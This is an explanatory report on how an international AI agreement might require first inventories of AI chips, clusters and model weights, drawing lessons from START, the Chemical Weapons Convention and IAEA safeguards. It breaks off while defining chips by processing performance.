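# Baseline Declarations of AI Chips, Clusters and Model Weights in International Agreements

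## What a baseline declaration is and why an AI agreement would need one

A baseline declaration is the first inventory that a state submits under an international agreement. It lists what the state holds on a set cut-off date. In an agreement on artificial intelligence, the inventory would cover specialised AI chips, the data centres that house them and trained models. The other parties would check it through inspections and intelligence, and measure every later change against it. The START nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency all begin with such inventories. As of December 2026, no international agreement requires one for AI.

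### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this purpose, and some cloud companies design their own equivalents, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). For the most demanding work, developers link thousands of chips in a data centre into a cluster, so that the chips can share one task. A covered cluster is one large enough that an agreement would require a state to declare it.

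Training is the task that needs the largest clusters. A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Today's models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. When training ends, the weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference.

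Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations it took. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At half that speed, a common assumption for real workloads, 1,000 H100s would need about 46 days for a run of DeepSeek-R1's size, and 20,000 would need a little over two days. The number of chips a state holds therefore limits how much training it can do in a given time, which is why most thinking about AI agreements starts with chips.

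Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, converts each chip by comparing its top speed in eight-bit arithmetic with the H100's. By this measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100e. A single speed figure leaves out chips' other strengths and weaknesses, so two states with the same H100e total may not have the same ability to train a model.

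### The size of the world stock

All public totals for the world's AI chips are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports to estimate a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world stock. That implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e, with a range of 19 to 26 million because "roughly 3%" is rounded.

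Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than twelve months old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions kept growing at that rate in 2026, the stock would reach nearly 60 million H100e by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how fast a declaration would go out of date. If two states chose cut-off dates six months apart, the stock would be much larger at the later date.

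A few companies own most of this capacity, and most of it is in a few countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If those two states declared everything, their declarations alone would cover about four-fifths of the total.

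### What the starting count is for

Two states that agree to freeze their computing capacity, or to cut it by a third, need a figure for how much each has at the start. A licensing scheme has to begin with a list of those who already hold computing capacity. Without that list, an inspector who finds a cluster cannot tell whether its operator has evaded the scheme or has not yet entered it.

A ban on new chips seems at first to escape the problem, because it concerns only the future. In practice the parties would check it with a material balance, an account of the kind that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium and plutonium:

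stock today = stock at the cut-off date + chips produced and imported − chips exported and destroyed

A few firms make nearly all AI chips, so the parties could track production closely from the day the agreement took effect. But the count of chips that already exist at the cut-off date has to come from a declaration, and any error in that count carries over into every later total.

The stricter an agreement is, the more it depends on a baseline, because existing chips will make up a larger share of the stock. The parties could track only new chips and wait for the old ones to become an insignificant share, but this works only while production keeps growing. On the extrapolation above, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would make up less than 40% of the stock a year later. An agreement to limit AI would probably slow or end that growth. If production stopped, the chips that predate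 the agreement would be nearly the whole stock until they wore out.

An agreement that exempts existing systems also needs a record of models. Scher and colleagues would prohibit large new training runs but let people keep using today's AI. Their monitors would first determine whether a group of chips is running an existing model or training a new one, so they would need to know which models existed at the cut-off date. Without a record, a developer could secretly train a forbidden model and then present it as an old one.

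### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if the declared items exist and are as described, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare.

Suppose a state has five data centres, each holding 20,000 H100s, and declares only four of them. Inspectors visit the four sites, count every chip and check every serial number against the register, the structured list that makes up the declaration. They find no discrepancy, because every entry in the register is true. But the fifth data centre is still running, and the state could use its 20,000 chips to repeat a training run of DeepSeek-R1's size every two or three days.

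More inspections of the four declared sites, however thorough, would not help the other parties find the undeclared one. Requiring the state to halve its capacity would make the problem worse. The state could destroy 40,000 of its 80,000 declared chips in front of witnesses and keep the other 40,000 along with the 20,000 it had hidden, which would raise the hidden share from a fifth to a third. To find the undeclared site, the other parties need evidence from outside the declaration, such as manufacturers' sales records, electricity data or satellite images.

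A similar case has come up in enforcing US export controls. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 across the company's sites. Nobody has proved where the remaining 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Checking the 86,000 alone would not have revealed the gap, which appeared only when that count was compared with the import figure from a separate set of records.

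A state can gain by declaring too much as well as too little. If the agreement freezes each party at its declared level, a state that lists chips it does not have can acquire real ones later without exceeding its limit. A state could also declare a model finished when its training still had months to run. Both are failures of correctness, and inspectors have a fair chance of catching the first, since they can ask to see the chips.

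### Why chips, clusters and weights need different records

Chips are the easiest of the three to count. Each has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time, and few companies design them. Epoch AI tracks the products of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, and judges that these five companies' chips provide by far the largest part of global AI capacity. Chips designed by Meta and Microsoft add a much smaller amount. So for most chips, there should be a maker's record to check against the owner's. But chips are small and valuable, and a buyer can resell them or ship them abroad.

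A cluster is harder to hide than a chip because it occupies a building and needs electricity and cooling. By The Decoder's account, the 15 million H100e of January 2026 required over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100e draws about 70 megawatts, which a grid operator will notice. A cluster of 16, the size above which the MIRI draft would require monitoring, draws about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. A cluster is also harder to define, because its owner can split it between two buildings or join it to another without adding or destroying any chips. A register would therefore have to record where each chip is and how the chips are connected, as well as how many there are.

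Model weights differ from chips and clusters because they are easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original intact and may leave no trace, so a declaration of "three copies" would be hard to verify when signed and could be out of date within a week. A state can usefully declare that a particular model existed by the cut-off date. This helps settle later disputes over which models are new, but it doesn't show who else has the file.

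The three parts of the register would often come from different companies as well. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does not have access to a large portion of Google's capacity. A government drawing up a declaration would therefore have to collect information about chips and buildings from one set of firms and about models from another, then match the two. A Chinese company may also train a model on rented chips in a third country, so the agreement would have to settle which state declares what.

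### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. The United States and China held a first dialogue on it in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next round due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House's fact sheet does not define an incident ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would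 follow an alert.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of a military pledge. Neither account mentions an inventory of chips or models. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

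A declaration would require much more of both governments than an incident channel does. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global regulation of AI. In the same week, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These export controls complicate a baseline because a complete Chinese declaration would have to list smuggled chips, which would show Washington what its controls had failed to stop. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

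The proposals that would need an inventory come from researchers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that states verify limits on training partly by monitoring the chip supply chain, to prevent anyone from amassing a large number of untracked chips. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, goes furthest. It would have a coalition under US and Chinese leadership locate existing chips, move large concentrations of them into monitored facilities and track all new production. The draft does not rely on states' own reports alone to find existing chips. It would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections (visits that one party demands to a site it suspects) and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

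## How START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and IAEA safeguards made their first inventories

The closest precedents for a first inventory of AI come from nuclear and chemical arms control. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards agreements allow states without nuclear weapons to use uranium and plutonium for peaceful purposes as long as inspectors can account for the material.

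All of these agreements give each state a deadline for declaring what it has, specify what the declaration must contain and provide for inspectors to check it on site. Under START I, the two sides inspected each other. The others use international inspectors, from the IAEA for safeguards and from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

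### START I's data base

START I's inventory is the Memorandum of Understanding on the data base, a document attached to the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments agreed in late 1990 to use 1 September 1990 as the cut-off date. Because that date had already passed, neither side could rearrange its forces for the count. The early date also gave each side several months to study the other's figures before they signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, so neither had to accept a limit without knowing what the other claimed to have.

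The START data base gives the number, type, location and technical characteristics of each side's long-range missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. It also lists the bases, repair shops, storage depots and test ranges that served them, including some that inspectors had no right to visit. The main items were few, with Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* counting only 2,246 American missiles and bombers in 1990 and 2,500 Soviet ones.

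Some of START's drafting rules would suit a register of chips. Listing a figure did not mean that the other side accepted it, except for a few figures that the parties marked as agreed, such as the number of warheads attributed to each type of missile. Either side could therefore question an entry later without being told that it had already accepted the figure.

The negotiators also kept strictly to the cut-off date of 1 September 1990. The Soviet Union got rid of twelve launchers on an old submarine before it signed the treaty, but they stayed in the data base because they had existed on that date. They were due to be removed at the first update. A truthful entry could also exceed a treaty limit. The Soviet Union listed 37 fixed test launchers when the treaty would allow only 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty took effect.

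The parties agreed that the START data base would list a missile submarine at its home base even when it was in a shipyard for repair. This kept inspectors out of shipyards, where the navies could not protect sensitive equipment, and satellites could generally track the submarines. Owners of AI chips might ask for a similar rule for hardware that is away for repair, but satellites could not track those chips.

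Within 30 days of signature, each side also had to hand over a diagram of every site open to inspection. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required the diagram to be to scale and to show the site's boundary, its road and rail entrances, and a reference point with coordinates. It also required the diagram to show every structure meant for declared items and large enough to hold them, unless the items could not fit through its doors. Coordinates had to be given to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and a minute of latitude is just under two kilometres. If two sites of similar appearance lay within a minute of each other, the declaring side had to add seconds.

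The diagrams fixed the area that inspectors could search. They were also the most sensitive part of the declaration, and neither side could publish the other's diagrams or coordinates without its consent. The US State Department's *START Treaty Articles* show that either party could publish the numbers as of 1 September 1990 and the photographs of each type of weapon without such consent. A register of data centres could likewise make totals public and keep floor plans confidential.

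### Keeping the data current

START I took effect on 5 December 1994, more than three years after it was signed (Arms Control Association, *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces*, 1997). In the meantime, the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency explained that the treaty could not enter into force until Ukraine had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

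The delay did little harm to the inventory, because the treaty required the parties to compile it again. The US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* gives each party 30 days from the treaty's entry into force to supply a complete new set of data, current as of that date. After that, the parties exchanged full updates every six months and had to report most individual changes within five days.

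AI would need the same approach, because the stock of chips has been growing so fast that a register a year out of date would miss most chips.

START I needed extra rules for missiles on trucks and trains because they were easier to hide than missiles in fixed silos. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that, before the treaty, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built and worried that some might stay hidden and uncounted. The treaty therefore gave every mobile land-based missile a unique identifier, and each party had to report the identifiers of all its existing missiles within 30 days of entry into force. If a party moved one of these missiles between sites off its launcher, the party had to report the move and the identifier within 48 hours of the missile's arrival.

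The missile identifiers are the part of START I closest to what a chip register would need, but they covered only the missiles that the Soviet Union declared. They made it harder to swap a hidden missile for a declared one, because an inspector who found a missile without a listed identifier would have had proof of a violation. They could not show how many missiles had existed in the first place, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence and, over the years, on nothing unexpected turning up.

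### The first inspections under START I

Inspectors had to be able to recognise the missiles before they could count them. Under a separate agreement, each side had to exhibit one missile of each type within 240 days of signing the treaty, so that the other side could measure it. Any type not exhibited by then had to be exhibited within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. At similar exhibitions, inspectors learned to tell bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles from those that did not.

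START inspectors could rely on tape measures because a missile's length and diameter usually identify its type. An American team could bring five 30-metre tapes and ten 3-metre ones, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*.

The treaty next allowed baseline data inspections from the 45th to the 165th day after entry into force, a period that would have begun on 19 January 1995. According to Govan, the 120 days actually began on 1 March. The United States had about 70 sites to cover in the four successor states, so it would have needed to inspect four a week to visit them all.

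At each site, inspectors compared the weapons present with the declared numbers and types. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* also describes their right to confirm that the site held no other missiles or launchers of the kinds the treaty covered. The baseline inspections therefore tested the declarations' correctness at every site inspected, but their completeness only inside the boundaries on the site diagrams. The treaty allowed "suspect-site" inspections only at factories on an agreed list, and only to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. Each side depended on its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, to find weapons anywhere else.

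After day 165, each side could carry out up to 15 inspections a year to check the updated data, with no more than two at any one facility. Suspect-site inspections counted toward the same quota. The parties therefore checked the inventory thoroughly only once, at the start, and then relied on notifications and random visits to keep it accurate.

Two American missiles, Minuteman II and Minuteman III, used the same first stage, so inspectors could not tell by looking or measuring which missile a first stage belonged to. The United States put permanent labels on the stages with the Roman numerals II and III. The labels helped with counting, but inspectors were relying on marks that the inspected side had applied. Inspectors would often face the same problem with chips, since two processors of different speeds can look much the same.

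### The missile in the museum

The first American declaration under START mistakenly omitted a Poseidon submarine-launched missile on display at the museum in the Washington Navy Yard. Russian inspectors noticed it there. The treaty exempted missiles that had gone on display before signature, but still required each side to list them.

The US delegation explained the omission in a few sentences at a meeting of the treaty's implementation commission, according to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995). It said the missile was an inert mock-up that had stood there since 1980 and had been left off the list inadvertently. The United States promised to add it at the next six-monthly update.

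The mock-up had no military value and had been on display for 15 years, so nobody had reason to suspect deliberate concealment. But a government with only a few thousand items to list, and every incentive to list them accurately, had overlooked one. A state declaring millions of chips will make many more such mistakes, so the agreement needs a routine way to correct them.

The error stayed small because START I's regular updates gave the United States an obvious occasion to correct the list, and its commission gave Russia a place to raise the issue without making a formal accusation. The parties also learned from this error, or at least from similar ones. In October 1996 they confirmed that exempt displays belonged on the list so that nobody would confuse them with newer ones, and agreed to notify each other when they moved one.

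The same reasoning applies to AI hardware that an agreement exempts, such as old chips in museums or broken ones kept for parts. If the register leaves these out, inspectors who find one cannot tell whether it is exempt or was hidden.

### New START and its inherited baseline

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and the United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, on 8 April 2010. Each side had 45 days from signature to supply its site diagrams, and they exchanged them in May, according to Defence IQ's timeline. The numbers were due later, in the first full data exchange. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives the deadline for that exchange as 45 days after entry into force, with data current as of the day the treaty took effect. Inspections could begin 60 days after entry into force.

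New START took effect on 5 February 2011, so the data were due by 22 March and inspectors could travel from 6 April. According to a State Department fact sheet reported by Inside Defense, the United States declared 882 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia declared 521. The treaty limited each side to 700, starting seven years after it took effect. The United States had to cut its force by about a fifth, while Russia could have added to its own. A common ceiling requires different changes from parties that start at different levels, so nobody can judge how fair it is until the baseline is known.

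New START did not include baseline inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the United States already had baseline data on the Russian sites from START I inspections. Those data were still usable after 16 months in which neither side had any right to inspect, because missiles stay in service for decades and both sides knew roughly what the other was building. An AI register would be too out of date to use after 16 months without inspections.

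Experience also made it possible to lower the annual limit on inspections from 28 under START I to 18 under New START. A single visit to a missile or bomber base could now accomplish what had previously taken two, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that only 35 Russian sites were left to cover. New START extended unique identifiers from mobile missiles to every missile and heavy bomber.

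It also protected inspectors from wasted journeys. When a team arrived, its escorts had to say how many deployed missiles or bombers were at the chosen base. If fewer than half of the base's land-based missiles were there, the team could pick another base or go home without using up an inspection. A similar rule would be useful at a data centre whose operator has just sent away a large share of its chips.

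New START worked well at first. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications exchanged in the first 11 months, along with 16 inspections by the United States and 17 by Russia. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the parties extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

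The two governments had been counting each other's missiles for a quarter of a century when the exchange broke down. The counting procedures were sound, but they depended on each side's willingness to admit the other's inspectors, which ended because of a war unrelated to the inventory.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Article III requires each state to submit its declarations to the OPCW within 30 days after the Convention enters into force for that state, so the original parties had until 29 May 1997.

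Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must first declare whether it has any chemical weapons, even if the answer is no. A state that has them must give their precise location, the total quantity of each chemical and a detailed inventory. The Convention's Verification Annex requires this information for each storage facility, along with the facility's coordinates and a diagram. The state must also report any chemical weapons on its territory that belong to another country and submit a general plan for destroying its own.

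Article III also requires a state to declare every facility that has produced chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, and every transfer or receipt of such weapons since that date. Under START I, the parties declared only what they held at the time. A history lets inspectors compare what the factories could have made with what is in storage, and ask what happened to the rest. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a record of purchases, imports and disposals starting several years before the cut-off date.

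The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts weapons that would be impractical to count. A state need not declare weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried, or weapons that it dumped at sea before 1985.

As soon as a state submits its declaration, it must give inspectors access to the declared weapons, and from then on it may move them only to a place where it will destroy them. Inspectors identify the chemicals, count the munitions and can apply seals or markers to keep the inventory accurate between visits. The ban on movement prevents a state from showing the same stock at two sites in turn. A similar ban would be hard to apply to AI chips, because companies use them every day and replace them often, but a short freeze on moving chips between sites during the first count might be acceptable.

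Eight states had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together 94% of the total. AI computing power is similarly concentrated, so an AI inventory would also depend mainly on whether two declarations were right. Syria's chemical weapons declaration is the best-known example of an incomplete one.

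The Convention also covers private industry, which START I hardly touched. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is used to make plastics, and thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, is a solvent in inks. The Convention sorts such chemicals into schedules by the danger they pose and requires states to declare plants that handle more than a given amount. The threshold is one tonne a year for most chemicals on Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, and 30 tonnes a year for those on Schedule 3, which includes phosgene. States had to submit these industrial declarations within the same 30 days.

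Many governments, including the United States, missed that deadline. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that compelled companies to report. The government submitted its industrial declaration in 2000, about three years late. It could declare its own weapons on time because it owned them, but to declare companies' factories it first needed legal powers, reporting forms and rules to protect trade secrets. Almost all AI chips belong to companies, so a 30-day deadline would be realistic only if the parties had passed the necessary laws before the agreement took effect.

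### The initial report to the IAEA

The IAEA's procedure is the most relevant for accounting because nuclear material constantly moves through factories and changes hands. It comes from INFCIRC/153, a model agreement the agency published in the early 1970s. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign agreements based on this text and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

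Paragraph 62 requires an initial report on all this material. The report must show what the state held on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the state must send it within 30 days of that date. If an agreement takes effect on 10 March, for example, the report covers holdings on 31 March and is due by 30 April. Negotiators therefore don't have to argue about the cut-off date, and the timing suits companies that close their books at the end of each month.

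The agency uses the report to draw up its own inventory of the state's nuclear material, which it updates from later reports and its inspectors' findings. If a state revises its figures, the agency can see what changed. Under START I, by contrast, each side kept its own copy of the data base.

The state must also describe each facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how material flows through it and how the operator measures that material. For existing facilities, the state provides this design information while it negotiates the practical arrangements with the agency, a process that is supposed to take no more than 90 days. Inspectors can visit to check that a plant matches its description. They need the layout to decide where to measure and where to put cameras and seals, and an undeclared pipe or door could make their measurements worthless. The equivalent for a data centre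 would be a plan of the halls, the power supply and the network that links the chips.

The agency then uses ad hoc inspections to check the initial report and any changes since its date. A state can ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium.

Private companies own much of the nuclear material under safeguards, just as they own most AI chips. INFCIRC/153 deals with this by requiring every state to run a national system of accounting and control. Companies report to their government, and the government reports to the IAEA, which checks the results independently. An AI agreement would need a national office in each state to do the same job.

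### Material balance and the significant quantity

After the initial report, the IAEA follows the material by means of a material balance. Each facility consists of one or more areas, and the operator draws up an account for each:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is the physical inventory, the amount staff measure after stopping work. Ideally, the difference would be zero.

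At a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, the measured amount almost never matches the records. Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel begins the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. According to its records, 600 kilograms should remain, but the staff measure 580. Someone may have stolen the missing 20 kilograms, or they may be stuck to the insides of pipes. They may also never have existed, because every measurement of a solution or a powder is slightly wrong.

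Inspectors judge such a gap against what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, which is roughly enough material that the agency cannot rule out a state making a nuclear bomb from it. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 20 kilograms of plutonium missing from the plant are two and a half significant quantities.

They are also well within the range of normal error. The agency expects a plutonium balance at this kind of plant to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the material handled, or 80 kilograms here. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 260 kilograms (33 significant quantities). The agency partly compensates by having plants close their balances more often and by adding cameras and seals,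 but at large plants it cannot rely on accounting alone.

Chips are much easier in this respect because they are separate items with serial numbers, like the sealed fuel assemblies that inspectors count at a power reactor. If a register lists 20,000 chips and inspectors count 19,950, either 50 chips are missing or the records are wrong. Measurement error cannot explain the difference. The discrepancy over Megaspeed's GPUs is of this kind and should have a definite explanation. The main errors would be clerical, arising when chips fail, a supplier replaces them under warranty or the owner scraps them without telling anyone.

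The idea of a significant quantity carries over less easily to AI, where it might be the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run before anyone noticed. The IAEA similarly aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn it into parts for a bomb in days or weeks. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics, and the agency has used the same figure for decades. The number of chips needed for a training run falls as chips and training methods improve, so the parties would have to revise their figure regularly.

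### Why the IAEA added a second declaration

A material balance covers only the material that enters the accounts. On paper, INFCIRC/153 applied to all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors spent their time at the sites the state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they visited.

In response, the IAEA approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol makes a second, broader declaration within 180 days. This declaration covers uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and activities that involve no nuclear material at the time, such as fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also check whether a state's mines, factories, research and imports are consistent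 with one another, and question a state that makes more centrifuge parts than its declared plants could use.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the longest study of what this history means for AI. Baker reviewed how nuclear agreements have worked in practice and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type. For inventories, the strongest systems were the safeguards agreements with an Additional Protocol, START I, New START and the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The systems that failed were weaker, above all the original IAEA safeguards, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

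This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations under the strong systems, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. The contrast between the two generations of IAEA safeguards is more informative because it points to the cause of the failures. Inspectors measured declared sites adequately but lacked information about everywhere else.

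### What carries over to AI chips

Baker concludes that most foreseeable difficulties with AI chips would be no worse than the ones states have already overcome, provided that states prepare. Companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. He roughly estimates that inspecting large-scale AI development in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. His two important assumptions are that engineers will develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and that developers cannot get around the rules by using ordinary consumer chips.

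He also notes that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, while the superpowers tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. This would favour starting soon with a modest declaration, perhaps of only the largest clusters. The objection is that strengthening a weak system can take too long. The superpowers needed only four years, from 1987 to 1991, to get from one treaty to the next, but the IAEA was 40 years old when it approved the Additional Protocol, and it took a scandal to prompt that.

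*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 study from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more parties, 47.4% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often.

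All ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. An AI treaty with many members would need both protections, and would have to take them from START rather than the Chemical Weapons Convention. These figures show what governments have been willing to sign, but not which arrangements caught more cheating.

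Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list differences between AI and the older cases, including dual use. They contrast sarin, which has no civilian purpose, with a GPU cluster that can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast holds for sarin but not for the Convention as a whole, whose industrial declarations cover chemicals with civilian uses, such as phosgene. Their point about staffing is harder to answer, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A baseline inspection needs many people at once, although counting chips and reading serial numbers requires less expertise than judging what a model can do.

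These precedents offer little help with model weights, which can be copied in a way that missiles, nerve agents and plutonium cannot. The comparison below therefore covers only chips.

| | Earlier inventories | What carries over to chips | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Fewer than 5,000 missiles and bombers on both sides in 1990 | Listing each item by type, site and unique identifier | Looking at every item: the world stock was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
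| Size | Satellites can see silos and submarines; a tape measure can identify a missile | Coordinates and site diagrams, for large data centres | Recognising an item by its dimensions, or tracking it from space |
| Ownership | Governments owned the missiles and chemical weapons; companies own many chemical plants and much nuclear material | A national office that collects data from companies and reports to an international body | A 30-day deadline, unless the reporting laws are already in place |
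| Form | Plutonium and uranium in bulk, which operators measure with some error | The material balance equation | An allowance for measurement error, since chips are numbered items |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, unchanged for decades | Setting a quantity and a detection time in advance | A fixed figure, because training needs fewer chips as technology improves |
| Rate of change | Missiles stay in service for decades; New START reused START I's baseline | A fresh count at entry into force, and prompt notice of changes | Relying on an old baseline after a gap in inspections |

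## Deciding which chips and clusters must be declared, and as of what date

Inspectors can judge whether a declaration is complete only if the agreement specifies what belongs in it. Under a vague rule, a state could leave out a hall full of processors and later argue that they were not AI chips, that the hall was too small to count, that the chips belonged to a foreign company or that they arrived after the cut-off date. Negotiators need to settle these points before the count begins.

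### Defining an AI chip

An agreement could define AI chips by what their makers designed them for, by how fast they are or by listing products.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines the chips it covers by purpose. They are chips designed mainly for AI, and may also include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI. This wording would cover a new type of processor as soon as it appeared, but it would also cause disputes, since a maker can change how it describes a chip without changing the chip. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and leave the precise definition to an annex.

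A performance test leaves less room for argument. The usual measure, which US export controls also use, is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

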